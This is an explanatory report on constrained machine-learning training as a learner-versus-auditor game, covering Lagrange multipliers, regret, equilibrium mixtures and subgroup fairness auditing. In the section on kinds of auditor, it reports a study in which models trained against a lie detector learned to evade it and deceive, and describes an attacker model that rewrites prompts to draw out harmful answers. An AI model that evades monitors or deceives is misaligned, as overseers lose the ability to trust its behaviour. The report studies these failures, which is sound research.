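# Training as a game between a learner and an auditor: when safety constraints hold and when they are evaded

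## Constrained training as a game between two players

Machine learning systems are usually trained to optimize a single number, such as accuracy or reward. Many must also respect a limit that this number doesn't measure. For example, a model that screens loan applications should not reject one racial group far more often than another, a robot should walk without overloading its joints, and a chatbot should help its users without giving instructions for harm. Constrained training adds such limits to the training process, and one common method treats it as a game between two opposing players, a learner and an auditor. The learner is the model being trained, which is rewarded for task performance and penalized for detected violations. The auditor is whatever detects those violations or sets the penalty for them, and can be as simple as one line of arithmetic or as complex as a second language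 model.

The penalty weight comes from the Lagrange multiplier, a much older optimisation technique, and most of the theorems come from game theory. Both are easiest to follow in an example small enough to solve by hand.

### Why a fixed penalty is hard to set

Suppose a learner has two policies, or rules for choosing actions. Policy A earns a reward of 10 and has a cost of 4, while policy B earns 4 and has a cost of 0. The limit on cost is 1. The simplest way to discourage cost is to multiply it by a fixed weight w and subtract the result from the reward, so A scores 10 − 4w and B scores 4. The two tie at w = 1.5. At any lower weight, training returns A, whose cost is four times the limit. At any higher weight, it returns B, which stays well inside the limit but earns less reward than the limit would allow. Changing the weight only switches training between A and B, so no weight produces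 a cost of 1.

Adding a policy C that earns 5 at a cost of exactly 1 would not help. C would be the best single policy within the limit, but a fixed penalty would never select it, because at every weight w at least one of A and B scores higher than C's 5 − w.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties, proves that smooth problems can behave the same way. Its example minimises cos x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below some level ε. Any penalty weight below 1 gives x = π/2, which violates the limit, while any weight above 1 gives x = 0, which satisfies the limit with room to spare but makes the objective as bad as possible. No weight gives the right answer, x = arcsin ε, which lies between the two. In general, a weighted sum can reach only the trade-offs on the convex envelope, the boundary traced by a string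 pulled tight around all the achievable points.

Even when a suitable weight exists, finding it takes trial and error, and each trial is a full training run. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven runs to find a weight that brought a neural network to 50% sparsity (half of its parameters at zero). In another experiment, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%, and they tried 20 weights across six orders of magnitude. The fourteen smallest weights left the average near 50%, with none above 54%, and the other six overshot to 75% or more. The researchers concede that a finer sweep might have found a weight that works. But a weight sets how much reward to give up for a given reduction in cost, while the requirement is a limit on the cost itself. Their argument applies only to strict limits. If a developer merely wants less of something, a fixed penalty may express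 that aim well enough.

### A price that moves

The alternative is to write the limit into the problem and let the penalty adjust until training meets it. Let R(π) be the reward of policy π, C(π) its cost and c the limit. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ · (C(π) − c)

where λ, the multiplier, is a price of zero or more on each unit of cost above the limit. (Papers that minimise a loss instead of maximising a reward reverse the signs, and a problem with several limits has one multiplier for each.) The learner chooses π to make L large, and the auditor chooses λ to make it small. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, describe the same quantity as a payment from one player to the other. The game is therefore zero-sum: whatever one player gains, the other loses.

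The auditor's half of the game is what enforces the limit. When the cost exceeds c, a higher λ lowers L, and without a cap on λ there is no floor, so a policy over the limit is never worth choosing. When the cost is below c, the auditor does best with a price of zero and the learner faces the plain reward. In practice the price moves in small steps,

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (C(π) − c))

with η as the step size. It rises while the policy breaks the limit and falls while there is slack. Setting η to zero brings back the fixed penalty. On the 70% task, Ramirez and colleagues hit the target with 15 of the 20 step sizes on the same grid, at 84% accuracy; the fixed weight that came closest gave 74%.

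A player's best response is its optimal move when the other player's strategy is fixed. In the example, the learner's best response is A to any price below 1.5 and B to any price above 1.5. The auditor's best response to A is to raise the price as far as it can, which makes B the better policy. Its best response to B is to drop the price to zero, which makes A better again. So no pair of single choices is stable. Neural networks can run into the same difficulty. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) illustrates a simple case in which the learner's best response breaks a constraint whatever the prices, so gradient training has no stable single model to converge to.

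Mixtures restore stability. A mixture is a randomised model that draws one of several trained models each time someone uses it. If the learner uses A with probability p and B otherwise, its expected reward is 4 + 6p and its expected cost is 4p. The limit caps p at one quarter, and the reward at that point is 5.5, against 4 for B alone. The Lagrangian becomes

L(p, λ) = 4 + λ + p · (6 − 4λ).

At λ = 1.5 the last term vanishes, and the learner gets 5.5 whatever p it chooses. At p = 1/4 the cost equals the limit, and L is 5.5 whatever the value of λ. Neither player can gain by changing its choice alone, so this is an equilibrium. In economic terms, the equilibrium λ means that each extra unit of permitted cost would add 1.5 to the reward, until the limit reaches 4 and A alone satisfies it.

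Cotter and colleagues prove that a problem with m limits needs a mixture of at most m + 1 models, so two are enough for one limit. The mixture keeps the limit only in expectation. In one use out of four, the limited quantity is still 4, which may be fine for electricity but is harder to accept for injuries.

A developer who knew the right penalty weight could not simply fix it at 1.5 and skip the game, because at that weight A, B and every mixture of them score the same, and nothing in the objective favors the quarter. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error for reward), compares this with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each move with equal probability, every strategy breaks even on average, but only picking each move with equal probability leaves that opponent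 nothing to exploit. The problem appears even in very small tasks. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and shows that no fixed weighting of the rewards for being there guarantees a policy that does so.

### Regret and average play

The players can find the mixture without anyone computing it. Suppose the penalty weight starts at 0, the step size is 0.2, and the learner best-responds to the current weight each round. The learner plays A three times as the weight rises to 1.8, then B twice as it falls to 1.4. From there, the learner repeats a four-round cycle, playing A once and then B three times.

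| Price | Learner plays | Reward | Cost | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | A | 10 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 2.0 | B | 4 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 1.8 | B | 4 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 1.6 | B | 4 | 0 | 1.4 |

Over the cycle, the learner uses A a quarter of the time, with an average cost of 1 and an average reward of 5.5. This average is the best solution, although the learner doesn't reach it in any single round.

Regret explains why this is no accident of the numbers. A player's regret is how much worse it did over all rounds than the best single fixed move would have done. For the learner over T rounds it is

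max over π of Σ L(π, λₜ) − Σ L(πₜ, λₜ)

and the auditor's regret has the same form with the roles reversed. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, gave a simple rule that keeps regret low against any opponent: hold a weight on each available move and shrink the weights of moves that do badly. With n moves and losses between 0 and 1, the player's average loss exceeds that of the best fixed strategy by at most √(2 ln n / T) + (ln n) / T, which goes to zero as the rounds accumulate. They also showed that when such a player meets an opponent who always best-responds, the average strategies of the two approach an equilibrium.

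In finite time the result is an approximate equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than a small amount ν by changing its own. For a mixture Q and a price λ, both of these must hold:

L(Q, λ) ≥ L(Q′, λ) − ν for every other mixture Q′

L(Q, λ) ≤ L(Q, λ′) + ν for every other allowed price λ′

The sum of the two average regrets bounds ν, which can be checked on the four-round cycle. The Lagrangian over the cycle totals 23.2. Playing B throughout would have given the learner 22.8, so its regret is −0.4, or −0.1 a round. Any constant price would have held the total to 22, so the auditor's regret is 1.2, or 0.3 a round. The average regrets sum to 0.2. At the average strategies, one quarter A and a price of 1.7, the learner can gain exactly that much by switching to B, which yields 5.7 instead of 5.5. Smaller steps narrow the swings in the price and bring its average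 closer to 1.5.

Which player follows the low-regret rule makes little difference. Agarwal and colleagues use it to set the prices and let the learner best-respond, as in the cycle above. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) reverse these roles in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*.

### Four kinds of auditor and two questions

So far the auditor has been a rule that updates the penalty weight, which needs only a measurement of the violation. Kearns and colleagues use an auditor that searches a very large family of subgroups for the one with the worst violation and puts the whole penalty on it. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the auditor is an attacker, a language model that rewrites prompts to draw out harmful answers. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*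 (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) uses a detector that reads a model's internal activations and scores its responses for deception. The detector stays fixed while the learner trains.

One question for all of these designs is whether the game settles. The classical theorems concern average play, but developers normally deploy the last iterate, the single model that exists when training stops. In the cycle above, that model is either A or B. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) reports the same alternation in a simulated walker under a height limit.

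The other question is whether the trained model obeys the rule once the game reaches equilibrium. Liu and colleagues prove that at equilibrium their defending model answers every possible prompt safely, and *MAGIC* (2026), which studies a similar game, has a comparable result. Both define a safe answer as one whose reward is not negative. Whether those answers are harmless in practice therefore depends on how well the reward tracks actual harm, and the theorems take the reward as given.

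A game can settle completely while the rule stays broken, as an example from Kearns and colleagues makes plain. Take a population that divides evenly by race and evenly by gender, with the two independent of each other, and a classifier that accepts black men and white women and nobody else. Its acceptance rates are these:

| | Men | Women | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
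| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor that compares acceptance rates by race and then by gender measures a gap of zero both times, so it has no reason to impose a penalty. If the labels in the training data happen to follow the same pattern as the classifier's decisions, the classifier also makes no errors, and the learner has nothing left to gain. The two players are then in an exact equilibrium, even though the classifier rejects all black women and white men, and the gap between groups defined by both race and gender is as large as possible.

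Auditor-specific evasion occurs when a learner passes the tests of the auditor it trained against but still breaks the rule those tests are meant to check. The term does not imply intent. The pattern in the table can arise simply because it improves accuracy and incurs no penalty. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations after applying standard methods to real data.

Other failures can look similar from outside. A learner may exceed a limit because the penalty has not yet risen far enough. The auditor can see this violation, and more rounds of training may fix it. A learner may also meet a limit on the training data but miss it on new data, a sampling error that a larger dataset can reduce. Neither remedy would fix the race-and-gender classifier, because both comparisons would show no difference even on the entire population.

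Training against a detector does not always lead to evasion. Cundy and Gleave got honest models under some training settings, but under others they got models that evaded the lie detector and deceived in more than 85% of their responses. The detector's scores are a poor guide to which kind of model training has produced. To find out, a developer needs a held-out auditor, which is a test or attacker that had no influence on training. For the classifier in the table, counting acceptances in each of the four combined groups would be enough.

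## What an equilibrium guarantees and what it assumes

The game behind the four-round cycle had only two policies and one limit. Cotter and colleagues prove a result for any number of limits. The result assumes nothing about the shape of the loss, so in principle it covers neural networks. They first show that low regret makes the players' average play an approximate equilibrium, and then that such an equilibrium gives a mixture that is nearly optimal and nearly within its limits.

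Here the learner picks a model θ to minimise a loss f(θ), and gᵢ(θ) is the amount by which that model exceeds limit i (negative if there is slack). With m limits, the Lagrangian is

L(θ, λ) = f(θ) + λ₁g₁(θ) + … + λₘgₘ(θ)

The learner wants L low and the auditor wants it high. The auditor may choose any prices of zero or more whose sum is at most R, a cap that the developer sets in advance. (From here on, R is this cap and not the reward.)

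### From low regret to an equilibrium

Let a be the learner's average regret per round and b the auditor's. By the definition of regret, over T rounds

average of L(θₜ, λₜ) ≤ min over θ of the average of L(θ, λₜ) + a

average of L(θₜ, λₜ) ≥ max over λ of the average of L(θₜ, λ) − b

Both lines start with the same number, the average payoff of the game as the players actually played it. Combining them removes it:

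max over λ of the average of L(θₜ, λ) − min over θ of the average of L(θ, λₜ) ≤ a + b

Now let Q be the mixture that draws one of the T models with equal probability, and let λ̄ be the average price vector. Against any fixed price λ, the average over rounds is exactly what Q scores, L(Q, λ). For any fixed model θ, the average is L(θ, λ̄), because the Lagrangian is linear in the prices. Writing ε for a + b gives

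max over λ of L(Q, λ) − min over θ of L(θ, λ̄) ≤ ε

The value of the average strategies, L(Q, λ̄), lies between those two terms, so the strategies form an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than ε by changing its own strategy.

The theorem holds without convexity. In a convex problem, the developer could also average the parameters of the T models into a single model, which would do at least as well as the mixture on the loss and on every limit. Averaging the weights of T different neural networks has no such guarantee, so the theorem is about a mixture.

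*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) uses this argument to extend the method of Agarwal and colleagues from yes-or-no decisions to several classes, with several fairness constraints at once.

### From an equilibrium to a nearly feasible mixture

The inequality above holds for any alternatives the two players might consider, so we can complete the proof by choosing informative ones.

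We can bound the loss by considering one alternative strategy for each player. If the auditor sets every penalty weight to zero, its term becomes f(Q). If the learner switches to θ*, the best single model that meets every limit, its term is at most f(θ*), because the weights multiply quantities that are zero or negative. So f(Q) ≤ f(θ*) + ε, which means the mixture's loss exceeds the best allowed model's by at most ε.

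To bound the violation, let v be the mixture's largest expected violation, and suppose it is positive. The learner keeps its mixture, while the auditor moves its whole budget R onto the limit with that violation and collects a penalty of Rv. The average prices were collecting at most ‖λ̄‖v, where ‖λ̄‖ is their sum. The move therefore gains at least (R − ‖λ̄‖)v. Since no move can gain more than ε,

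v ≤ ε / (R − ‖λ̄‖)

The denominator is the part of the budget that the auditor leaves unspent on average. If prices stay at the cap, nothing is left and the bound is infinite. This happens in the two-policy example if the developer caps the price at 1.2. At that price, policy A scores 6.4 and policy B scores 5.2, so the learner always plays A, and the cap stops the auditor from raising the price. Neither player can improve, so the game is at an exact equilibrium even though the cost is four times the limit.

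Ruling this out takes an assumption about the problem itself: that some model θ′ meets every limit with a margin of at least γ. Let B be the difference between the highest and lowest loss that any model can have. With the auditor's alternative at zero prices and the learner's at θ′, the inequality becomes

f(Q) − f(θ′) + γ‖λ̄‖ ≤ ε

The two losses differ by at most B, so

‖λ̄‖ ≤ (ε + B) / γ

If the average penalty weights had been high, the learner would have done better by switching to the cautious model θ′. A developer who knows γ can therefore set a cap on the weights that is higher than the auditor needs.

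### The theorem in numbers

Suppose the loss ranges over one unit (B = 1), some model satisfies every constraint by a margin of 0.1 (γ = 0.1), and training reaches an approximate equilibrium with ε = 0.01. The average Lagrange multipliers then sum to at most 1.01 / 0.1 = 10.1. Setting the cap on that sum to twice this bound, R = 20.2, leaves a gap of at least 10.1 between the sum and the cap, so the largest expected violation is at most 0.01 / 10.1, or about 0.001.

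Without a margin, the guarantee is much weaker. If the developer knows only that some model meets the limits, a cruder form of the same argument bounds the violation by (ε + B) / R, which is 0.05 here. Lowering this bound to 0.001 would take a cap R of about 1,000. Kearns and colleagues use a bound of this kind for their subgroups.

A high cap also slows convergence. Cotter and colleagues analyse a learner that finds the best model for the current prices in every round, against an auditor that adjusts prices by gradient steps. If D is the greatest possible length of the vector of violations, then after T rounds

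ε = R · D · √(2/T)

With D = 1, reaching ε = 0.01 takes 2 × (20.2 / 0.01)², or about 8 million rounds. Each round is a complete search for the best model, so a neural network would need about 8 million training runs. A tighter limit leaves even the most cautious model a smaller margin γ, and halving γ doubles the cap and roughly quadruples the number of rounds.

These are worst-case figures, and actual games can settle much sooner. In the four-round cycle, the reward has a range of 6, policy B has a margin of 1 and ε is 0.2, so the formula gives an upper bound of 6.2 on the average Lagrange multiplier. The actual average was 1.7. The algorithm from Agarwal and colleagues can stop before the worst-case number of rounds. In each round, it computes both players' best responses to the average play so far, and it stops once neither player would gain more than a chosen tolerance by switching.

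### When the optimiser falls short

The 8 million rounds assumed a learner that never misses the best model. If its search can end up to ρ above the true minimum, the formula becomes

ε = ρ + R · D · √(2/T)

More rounds shrink only the term that contains T. The auditor's regret arises because its penalties lag behind the learner's moves, and the average of these errors shrinks over a long game. But the learner's search can fall short by ρ in every round, which keeps the average shortfall at ρ however long the game runs. For example, a learner that never discovers policy B will play A forever, and the penalty will stay at its cap.

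A small ρ is also stricter than it looks, because it applies to the whole Lagrangian. In the worked example, with the Lagrange multipliers at their cap, the Lagrangian can range over about 40 units, so ρ = 0.01 requires finding its global minimum to within about 1/4,000 of that range. Nobody can certify that precision for a neural network. Cotter and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic, and their experiments use ordinary gradient training, which they say has no guarantee on a non-convex problem.

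Gradient training often works anyway. *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (2025) replaces the full search in each round with a single gradient step, and its experiments still produced models that met their constraints and performed well. These results are encouraging, but the theorem doesn't guarantee them. A weak search also makes the stopping rule unreliable. A learner that overlooks better models will underestimate how much it could gain by switching, so the game can appear to have reached an equilibrium when it hasn't.

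### A game that no single model can settle

Cotter and colleagues give a small example in which the learner picks a point in a rectangle, and three straight lines cut out a triangle of allowed points. The loss is strictly concave, meaning it curves downward in every direction. The auditor puts a weight on each of the three linear constraints. Adding the weighted constraints to the loss tilts it without changing its curvature, so the lowest point is always a corner of the rectangle. All four corners lie outside the triangle, so whichever one the learner picks, the auditor can gain by raising the weight on a violated constraint. The game therefore has no equilibrium in which the learner picks a single model.

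The consequences are easier to see with one parameter. Let x lie between −1 and 1, with loss 1 − x² and the limits x ≤ ½ and x ≥ −½. The learner's best response is always x = −1 or x = 1, and each breaks a limit. The best allowed choices are x = ½ and x = −½, with a loss of ¾. But a mixture that draws −1 and 1 equally often has a loss of 0 and an average x of 0, which is inside both limits. With both Lagrange multipliers at zero, this mixture is an exact equilibrium. The theorem's conclusion therefore holds, even though every draw breaks a limit.

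Limiting the distance |x| to ½ stops the two errors from cancelling, but it doesn't restore a single-model equilibrium. With a penalty weight of 1, the learner does equally well at x = 0 and x = ±1. The equilibrium mixture draws x = 0 half the time, and the other half it draws x = ±1, which is twice the permitted distance.

*A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2023) shows by example that averages can hide errors in forecasts too. A forecaster is calibrated if half of the cases to which it gives a probability of 50% turn out positive, and the same holds for every other probability. The example has two equally common kinds of case, one never positive and the other always positive. The first model gives them probabilities of 0% and 50%, and the second gives them 50% and 100%. An equal mixture of the two models is calibrated, because half of the cases it gives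 50% are positive. Neither model is calibrated by itself, because the cases the first gives 50% are always positive and the cases the second gives 50% never are.

### Fewer models, or only one

The theorem's mixture contains one model for each of the T rounds, which could be thousands of networks. Cotter and colleagues reduce this to at most m + 1 by choosing the models' weights with a linear program. The program minimises the average loss subject to m limits on average violation, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one. It always has an optimal solution at a vertex of the feasible region, where at least T constraints hold with equality. At most m + 1 of these can be the m limits and the sum constraint, so at least T − m − 1 weights must be zero, leaving at most m + 1 models in use.

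Solving the linear program can also improve the result, because it finds the best weights instead of using equal ones. On census data with four fairness limits, it cut 100 models to 3 and lowered the test error from 16.3% to 15.5%. On an image-recognition task, it kept one model.

Even a small mixture can be unwelcome. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, object that randomising makes decisions harder to explain and requires storing many models. But using the single model from an arbitrary round is risky. In their experiment with fairness limits, the current model broke at least one limit in 85% of the training iterations they plotted.

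Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026) explain in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* that, without convexity, optimal prices determine only an average of violations across several near-best models, not the violation of any particular one. For example, at a price of 1.5 in the two-policy game, the learner is indifferent between a cost of 4 and a cost of 0. A single model suffices when all the best responses to the optimal prices have the same violations. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) has the same difficulty with limits that apply at individual data points. Its non-convex guarantee covers at least one best response to the final prices, but not necessarily the one that training returns.

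There are several partial solutions. Elenter and colleagues prove that a best-responding model violates the constraints less as the network can represent more functions, if the losses are convex in the network's outputs (though not in its weights) and some further conditions hold. Haghtalab and colleagues get a solution from a single round by having the auditor best-respond in every round. Each round's payoff is then the worst-case score of the learner's play in that round. The learner's low regret keeps the average of these scores near the optimum, and at least one round must be no worse than the average. The learner's play in that round may be a mixture, but in their calibration games the learner can always choose a single predictor.

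Another option is to change the penalty. *AL-CoLe* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025) uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty on violations to the usual multiplier term. In the one-parameter example with |x| limited to ½, a multiplier of 1 and a squared penalty with weight 10 make x = ½ and x = −½ the learner's best responses. Both satisfy the limit exactly, with a loss of ¾, compared with ½ for the mixture. On data about whether defendants reoffend, the last model from augmented training was slightly more accurate than the last from ordinary training, and flipping a defendant's gender changed 1.5% of its predictions instead of 7.6%. The paper's convergence theorem removes the need for a mixture, but it still requires the learner's search to approach the global minimum.

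### From the measured violation to the real one

Even if the auditor measures almost no violation in the average play, a developer still needs to know how much the deployed model will violate the rule people actually care about. The accounting below is this report's own, not a published theorem. It starts from the auditor's measurement and changes one thing at a time.

| Violation | Model | What is checked | Data |
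|---|---|---|---|
| V₀ | Average of all rounds | What the auditor found | Training data |
| V₁ | Deployed model | What the auditor found | Training data |
| V₂ | Deployed model | What the auditor found | New data |
| V₃ | Deployed model | Worst violation in the auditor's class | New data |
| V₄ | Deployed model | The intended rule | New data |

With all five in the same units,

V₄ = V₀ + (V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + (V₃ − V₂) + (V₄ − V₃)

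This follows from arithmetic, and any of the four gaps in brackets can be negative. The theorem of Cotter and colleagues bounds V₀ but none of the gaps.

**Last iterate versus average (V₁ − V₀).** In the four-round cycle, V₀ is zero. The gap is 3 if training stops on policy A and −1 if it stops on policy B. Deploying the mixture removes this gap, at least in expectation.

**New data versus training data (V₂ − V₁).** In the census experiment, the model's rate of positive predictions for high-earning women had to be at least 95% of its rate for high earners overall, with matching rules for men, black people and white people. One three-model mixture reached 95.0% for women on the training data but 94.4% on the test data. Kearns and colleagues prove that the sampling error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes about four times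 as much data. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018), Cotter, Gupta and colleagues instead train the learner on one dataset and have the auditor set the penalties for breaking constraints on another, and they report a significant improvement. In a later comparison, in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (2023), splitting the data made constraints hold only marginally more often, and it made the error rate more variable because the learner had fewer examples to train on.

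**Worst violation versus what the auditor found (V₃ − V₂).** When there are only a few limits, the auditor can compute the violation of each one, so this gap is zero. The gap can be positive when the auditor has to search for the worst violation. Kearns and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, that for some natural families of subgroups no efficient algorithm can always find a serious violation when one exists. If the auditor misses a serious violation, it reports a small one and sets a low penalty, which gives the learner no incentive to change.

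**The intended rule versus what the auditor can express (V₄ − V₃).** For a classifier that accepts only black men and white women, V₀ to V₃ are all zero. If the intended rule is equal acceptance for all four combinations of race and gender, V₄ − V₃ is 100 percentage points.

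## Fair classification with an auditor that searches over subgroups

A classifier that accepts people at equal rates across races and across genders can still reject every black woman. To address this, the auditor can compare more groups. One way is to list the groups in advance and put a penalty on each. Another is to define a family of subgroups too large to list and have the auditor search it for the worst violation. A search would catch this classifier, but nobody can be sure that it has found the worst subgroup.

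### A penalty for each listed group

Agarwal and colleagues start with a list of a few groups, defined by a protected attribute such as race or sex, and their fairness rule compares the groups' rates. Under demographic parity, every group must have the same acceptance rate. A lender can meet this rule by choosing carefully in one group and at random in another, and the rule forbids even a perfect classifier if the groups repay at different rates. Equalized odds avoids both problems by requiring acceptance rates to match across groups among people whose true label is positive, and separately among people whose true label is negative.

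Each comparison gives two limits, one against a rate that is too high and one against a rate that is too low, and each limit has its own Lagrange multiplier. Once the auditor has set the multipliers, the learner's best response is an ordinary classification problem with different weights on the examples. Suppose 80% of a lender's applicants belong to one group and 20% to another, and the smaller group's acceptance rate is too low. Under demographic parity, a price of λ on that shortfall makes it cheaper by 4λ to accept anyone in the smaller group and dearer by λ to accept anyone in the larger one. The weight on each type of applicant changes as follows:

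| Applicant | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group, would repay | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Larger group, would default | 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Smaller group, would repay | 1 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Smaller group, would default | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2, with the label flipped to "accept" |

Any training routine that accepts weighted examples can solve this problem. Agarwal and colleagues used standard code for logistic regression and boosted decision trees. The finished model doesn't need an applicant's group as an input, because the group affects only the weights during training.

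With K limits, a cap of B on the sum of the multipliers and a largest possible violation of ρ, the game reaches tolerance ν within 4ρ²B² ln(K + 1)/ν² rounds. This bound grows slowly with K, and going from four limits to a million multiplies it by less than nine. But the auditor has to measure every limit in every round, and crossing 30 yes-or-no attributes produces more than a billion groups.

### A fairness rule weighted by group size

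Kearns and colleagues replace the list with a family of rules that define subgroups. A rule might be a conjunction, such as "black and female", or a linear threshold, which includes everyone for whom a weighted sum of protected attributes exceeds some cutoff. Most of their analysis concerns false positives, meaning people with a negative true label whom the classifier accepts. For a subgroup g, let

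α(g) = the share of all people who are in g and have a negative label

β(g) = the difference between the false-positive rate in g and the overall false-positive rate, ignoring its sign

The classifier is γ-fair if α(g) · β(g) ≤ γ for every subgroup in the family.

The weight α is included because the false-positive rate of a very small subgroup, such as one with three members, can't be estimated reliably. It also gives smaller subgroups less protection. At γ = 0.005, a subgroup with α = 10% may differ from the overall rate by 5 percentage points. A subgroup with α = 1% may differ by 50 points, and one below 0.5% has no protection.

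The family of subgroups cannot include every possible subgroup. Any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it misclassified, so a fairness requirement that covered every subgroup would forbid all imperfect classifiers. Kearns and colleagues therefore require the family to have a bounded VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexibly a set of rules can divide data. Even an infinite family of this kind can divide a given dataset in only finitely many ways, which lets them write the problem as a finite game.

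### How each player responds

As in the general game, the auditor's best response is to put its whole budget, C, on the worst violation, or to apply no penalty if no subgroup's violation exceeds γ. To find the worst subgroup, the auditor gives each person with a negative label a score equal to the learner's probability of accepting that person minus the overall false-positive rate. The subgroup with the largest total score has the worst excess of false positives. A second search with the signs reversed finds the worst shortfall.

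The learner again solves a weighted classification problem. Suppose the auditor has put a penalty of 10 on a subgroup with too many false positives, and this subgroup contains a fifth of the people with negative labels. A false positive inside the subgroup now adds 1 + 10 × 0.8 = 9 to the learner's loss, as much as nine ordinary errors. A false positive outside the subgroup adds 1 − 10 × 0.2 = −1, so it lowers the loss as much as correctly accepting a qualified person does. This happens because the rule only requires equal false positive rates, and the learner can move toward equal rates by wrongly accepting more people outside the subgroup.

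### Why auditing is as hard as learning

An auditor can check one named subgroup just by counting. Searching the whole family of subgroups is much harder because, as Kearns and colleagues prove, it is equivalent to a well-known learning problem.

If a classifier accepts half of all people and some subgroup has a size-weighted gap of γ in its acceptance rate, then membership in that subgroup predicts the classifier's decisions with an accuracy of at least ½ + γ. In the race-and-gender example, black women make up a quarter of the population and their acceptance rate is 50 percentage points below the overall rate, which gives a weighted gap of 0.125. Guessing "rejected" for black women and "accepted" for everyone else is right 75% of the time. Conversely, if a rule in the family predicts the decisions with accuracy ½ + γ, then either the people it picks out or the people it leaves out have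 a weighted gap of at least γ/2.

Finding an unfair subgroup therefore means finding a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions from protected attributes better than a coin flip. Computer scientists call this weak agnostic learning ("agnostic" because no rule in the family has to fit the data perfectly). Under standard complexity assumptions, no efficient algorithm solves it on every dataset, even for conjunctions or linear thresholds. An efficient auditor that always worked would contradict this result, because one could solve any hard learning problem of this kind by treating its labels as a classifier's decisions and using the auditor to find an unfair subgroup. The same argument applies to false positives if the auditor looks only at people whose true label is negative.

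These are worst-case results, but the equivalence is also useful in practice. It holds separately for each data distribution, so a learning method that works well on a particular dataset will also audit well on that dataset. Kearns and colleagues' auditor uses linear regression to predict the learner's decisions from the protected attributes, and the fitted rule defines the subgroup it reports.

When the auditor reports a subgroup with a large gap, anyone can confirm the gap by counting, but when it reports nothing, either there is no violation or linear regression failed to find one. Training makes this ambiguity worse because the learner has no incentive to remove violations that linear regression cannot detect.

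### Two ways to play the game

Kearns and colleagues give two algorithms. Both assume that each player can find its exact best response, which the hardness result rules out in general.

In one algorithm, the learner uses Follow the Perturbed Leader. Each round it adds up the losses that the auditor's past penalties imply for each example, adds random noise and picks the classifier with the lowest total. The noise makes the learner less likely to jump from one classifier to another when the penalties change slightly. This keeps its total regret over T rounds to at most 2n^¼(1 + C)√T, where n is the number of examples, so its average regret goes to zero as T grows. The auditor best-responds every round, which requires estimating the learner's random choice from many samples, each of them a separate training run.

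This algorithm reaches tolerance ν, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

T = 4√n · ln(2/δ) / ν⁴

rounds, with C set to 1/ν. The formula is polynomial, so the algorithm counts as efficient in theory. But for a dataset of 1,994 examples, a tolerance of 0.01 and 95% confidence, T is about 66 billion.

The other algorithm is fictitious play. In each round, the learner best-responds to the average of the auditor's past penalties, and the auditor best-responds to an equal mixture of the learner's past classifiers. The algorithm adds no noise, and each round needs only one classifier and one audit. Its guarantee is weaker, because average play approaches an equilibrium in the limit but no polynomial bound on the number of rounds is known. Kearns and colleagues chose fictitious play for their experiments because it is simpler and each round takes much less computation.

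### A guarantee too loose to explain the results

At an approximate equilibrium with tolerance ν, the size-weighted violation of every subgroup is at most

γ + (1 + 2ν)/C

This is the cruder bound from the general equilibrium theorem, applied to subgroups. With C = 10, the value used in the experiments, it permits violations of up to γ + 0.1 even at an exact equilibrium, where ν = 0. On the main dataset, a classifier trained with no fairness limit had a measured violation of 0.026, so it already met the bound.

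The bound hardly restricts an accurate classifier. A subgroup's size-weighted violation cannot exceed the share of all examples that are false positives, so any classifier that keeps this share below 10% satisfies the bound for every subgroup, whether or not it was trained for fairness.

The sharper form of the theorem relies on a model that meets every limit with some margin. A classifier that accepts nobody has no false positives, so it meets each limit with a margin of γ. On the main dataset its error rate is 0.30. If γ is 0.005 and the learner's mixture has an error rate of 0.16, the average penalties at equilibrium could sum to as much as (0.30 − 0.16)/0.005 = 28. This is above the cap of 10, so the theorem does not rule out penalties at the cap and gives no useful limit on the violation.

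Raising C to 200 would reduce the permitted excess to 0.005 but would require many more rounds. Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that they have no explicit theoretical guidance for choosing C, and they report that larger values did not change their findings qualitatively. Their algorithm may well work for the reasons the theory describes, but all the evidence that it works at C = 10 comes from the experiments.

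### Results on four datasets

The main dataset, Communities and Crime, describes 1,994 American communities. The learner predicts whether a community is in the top 30% for violent crime, so a false positive is a lower-crime community labeled high-crime. The 18 protected attributes mostly describe racial composition, including that of the local police. In the original experiment, error and unfairness oscillated at first, but most runs had roughly settled after 8,000 rounds.

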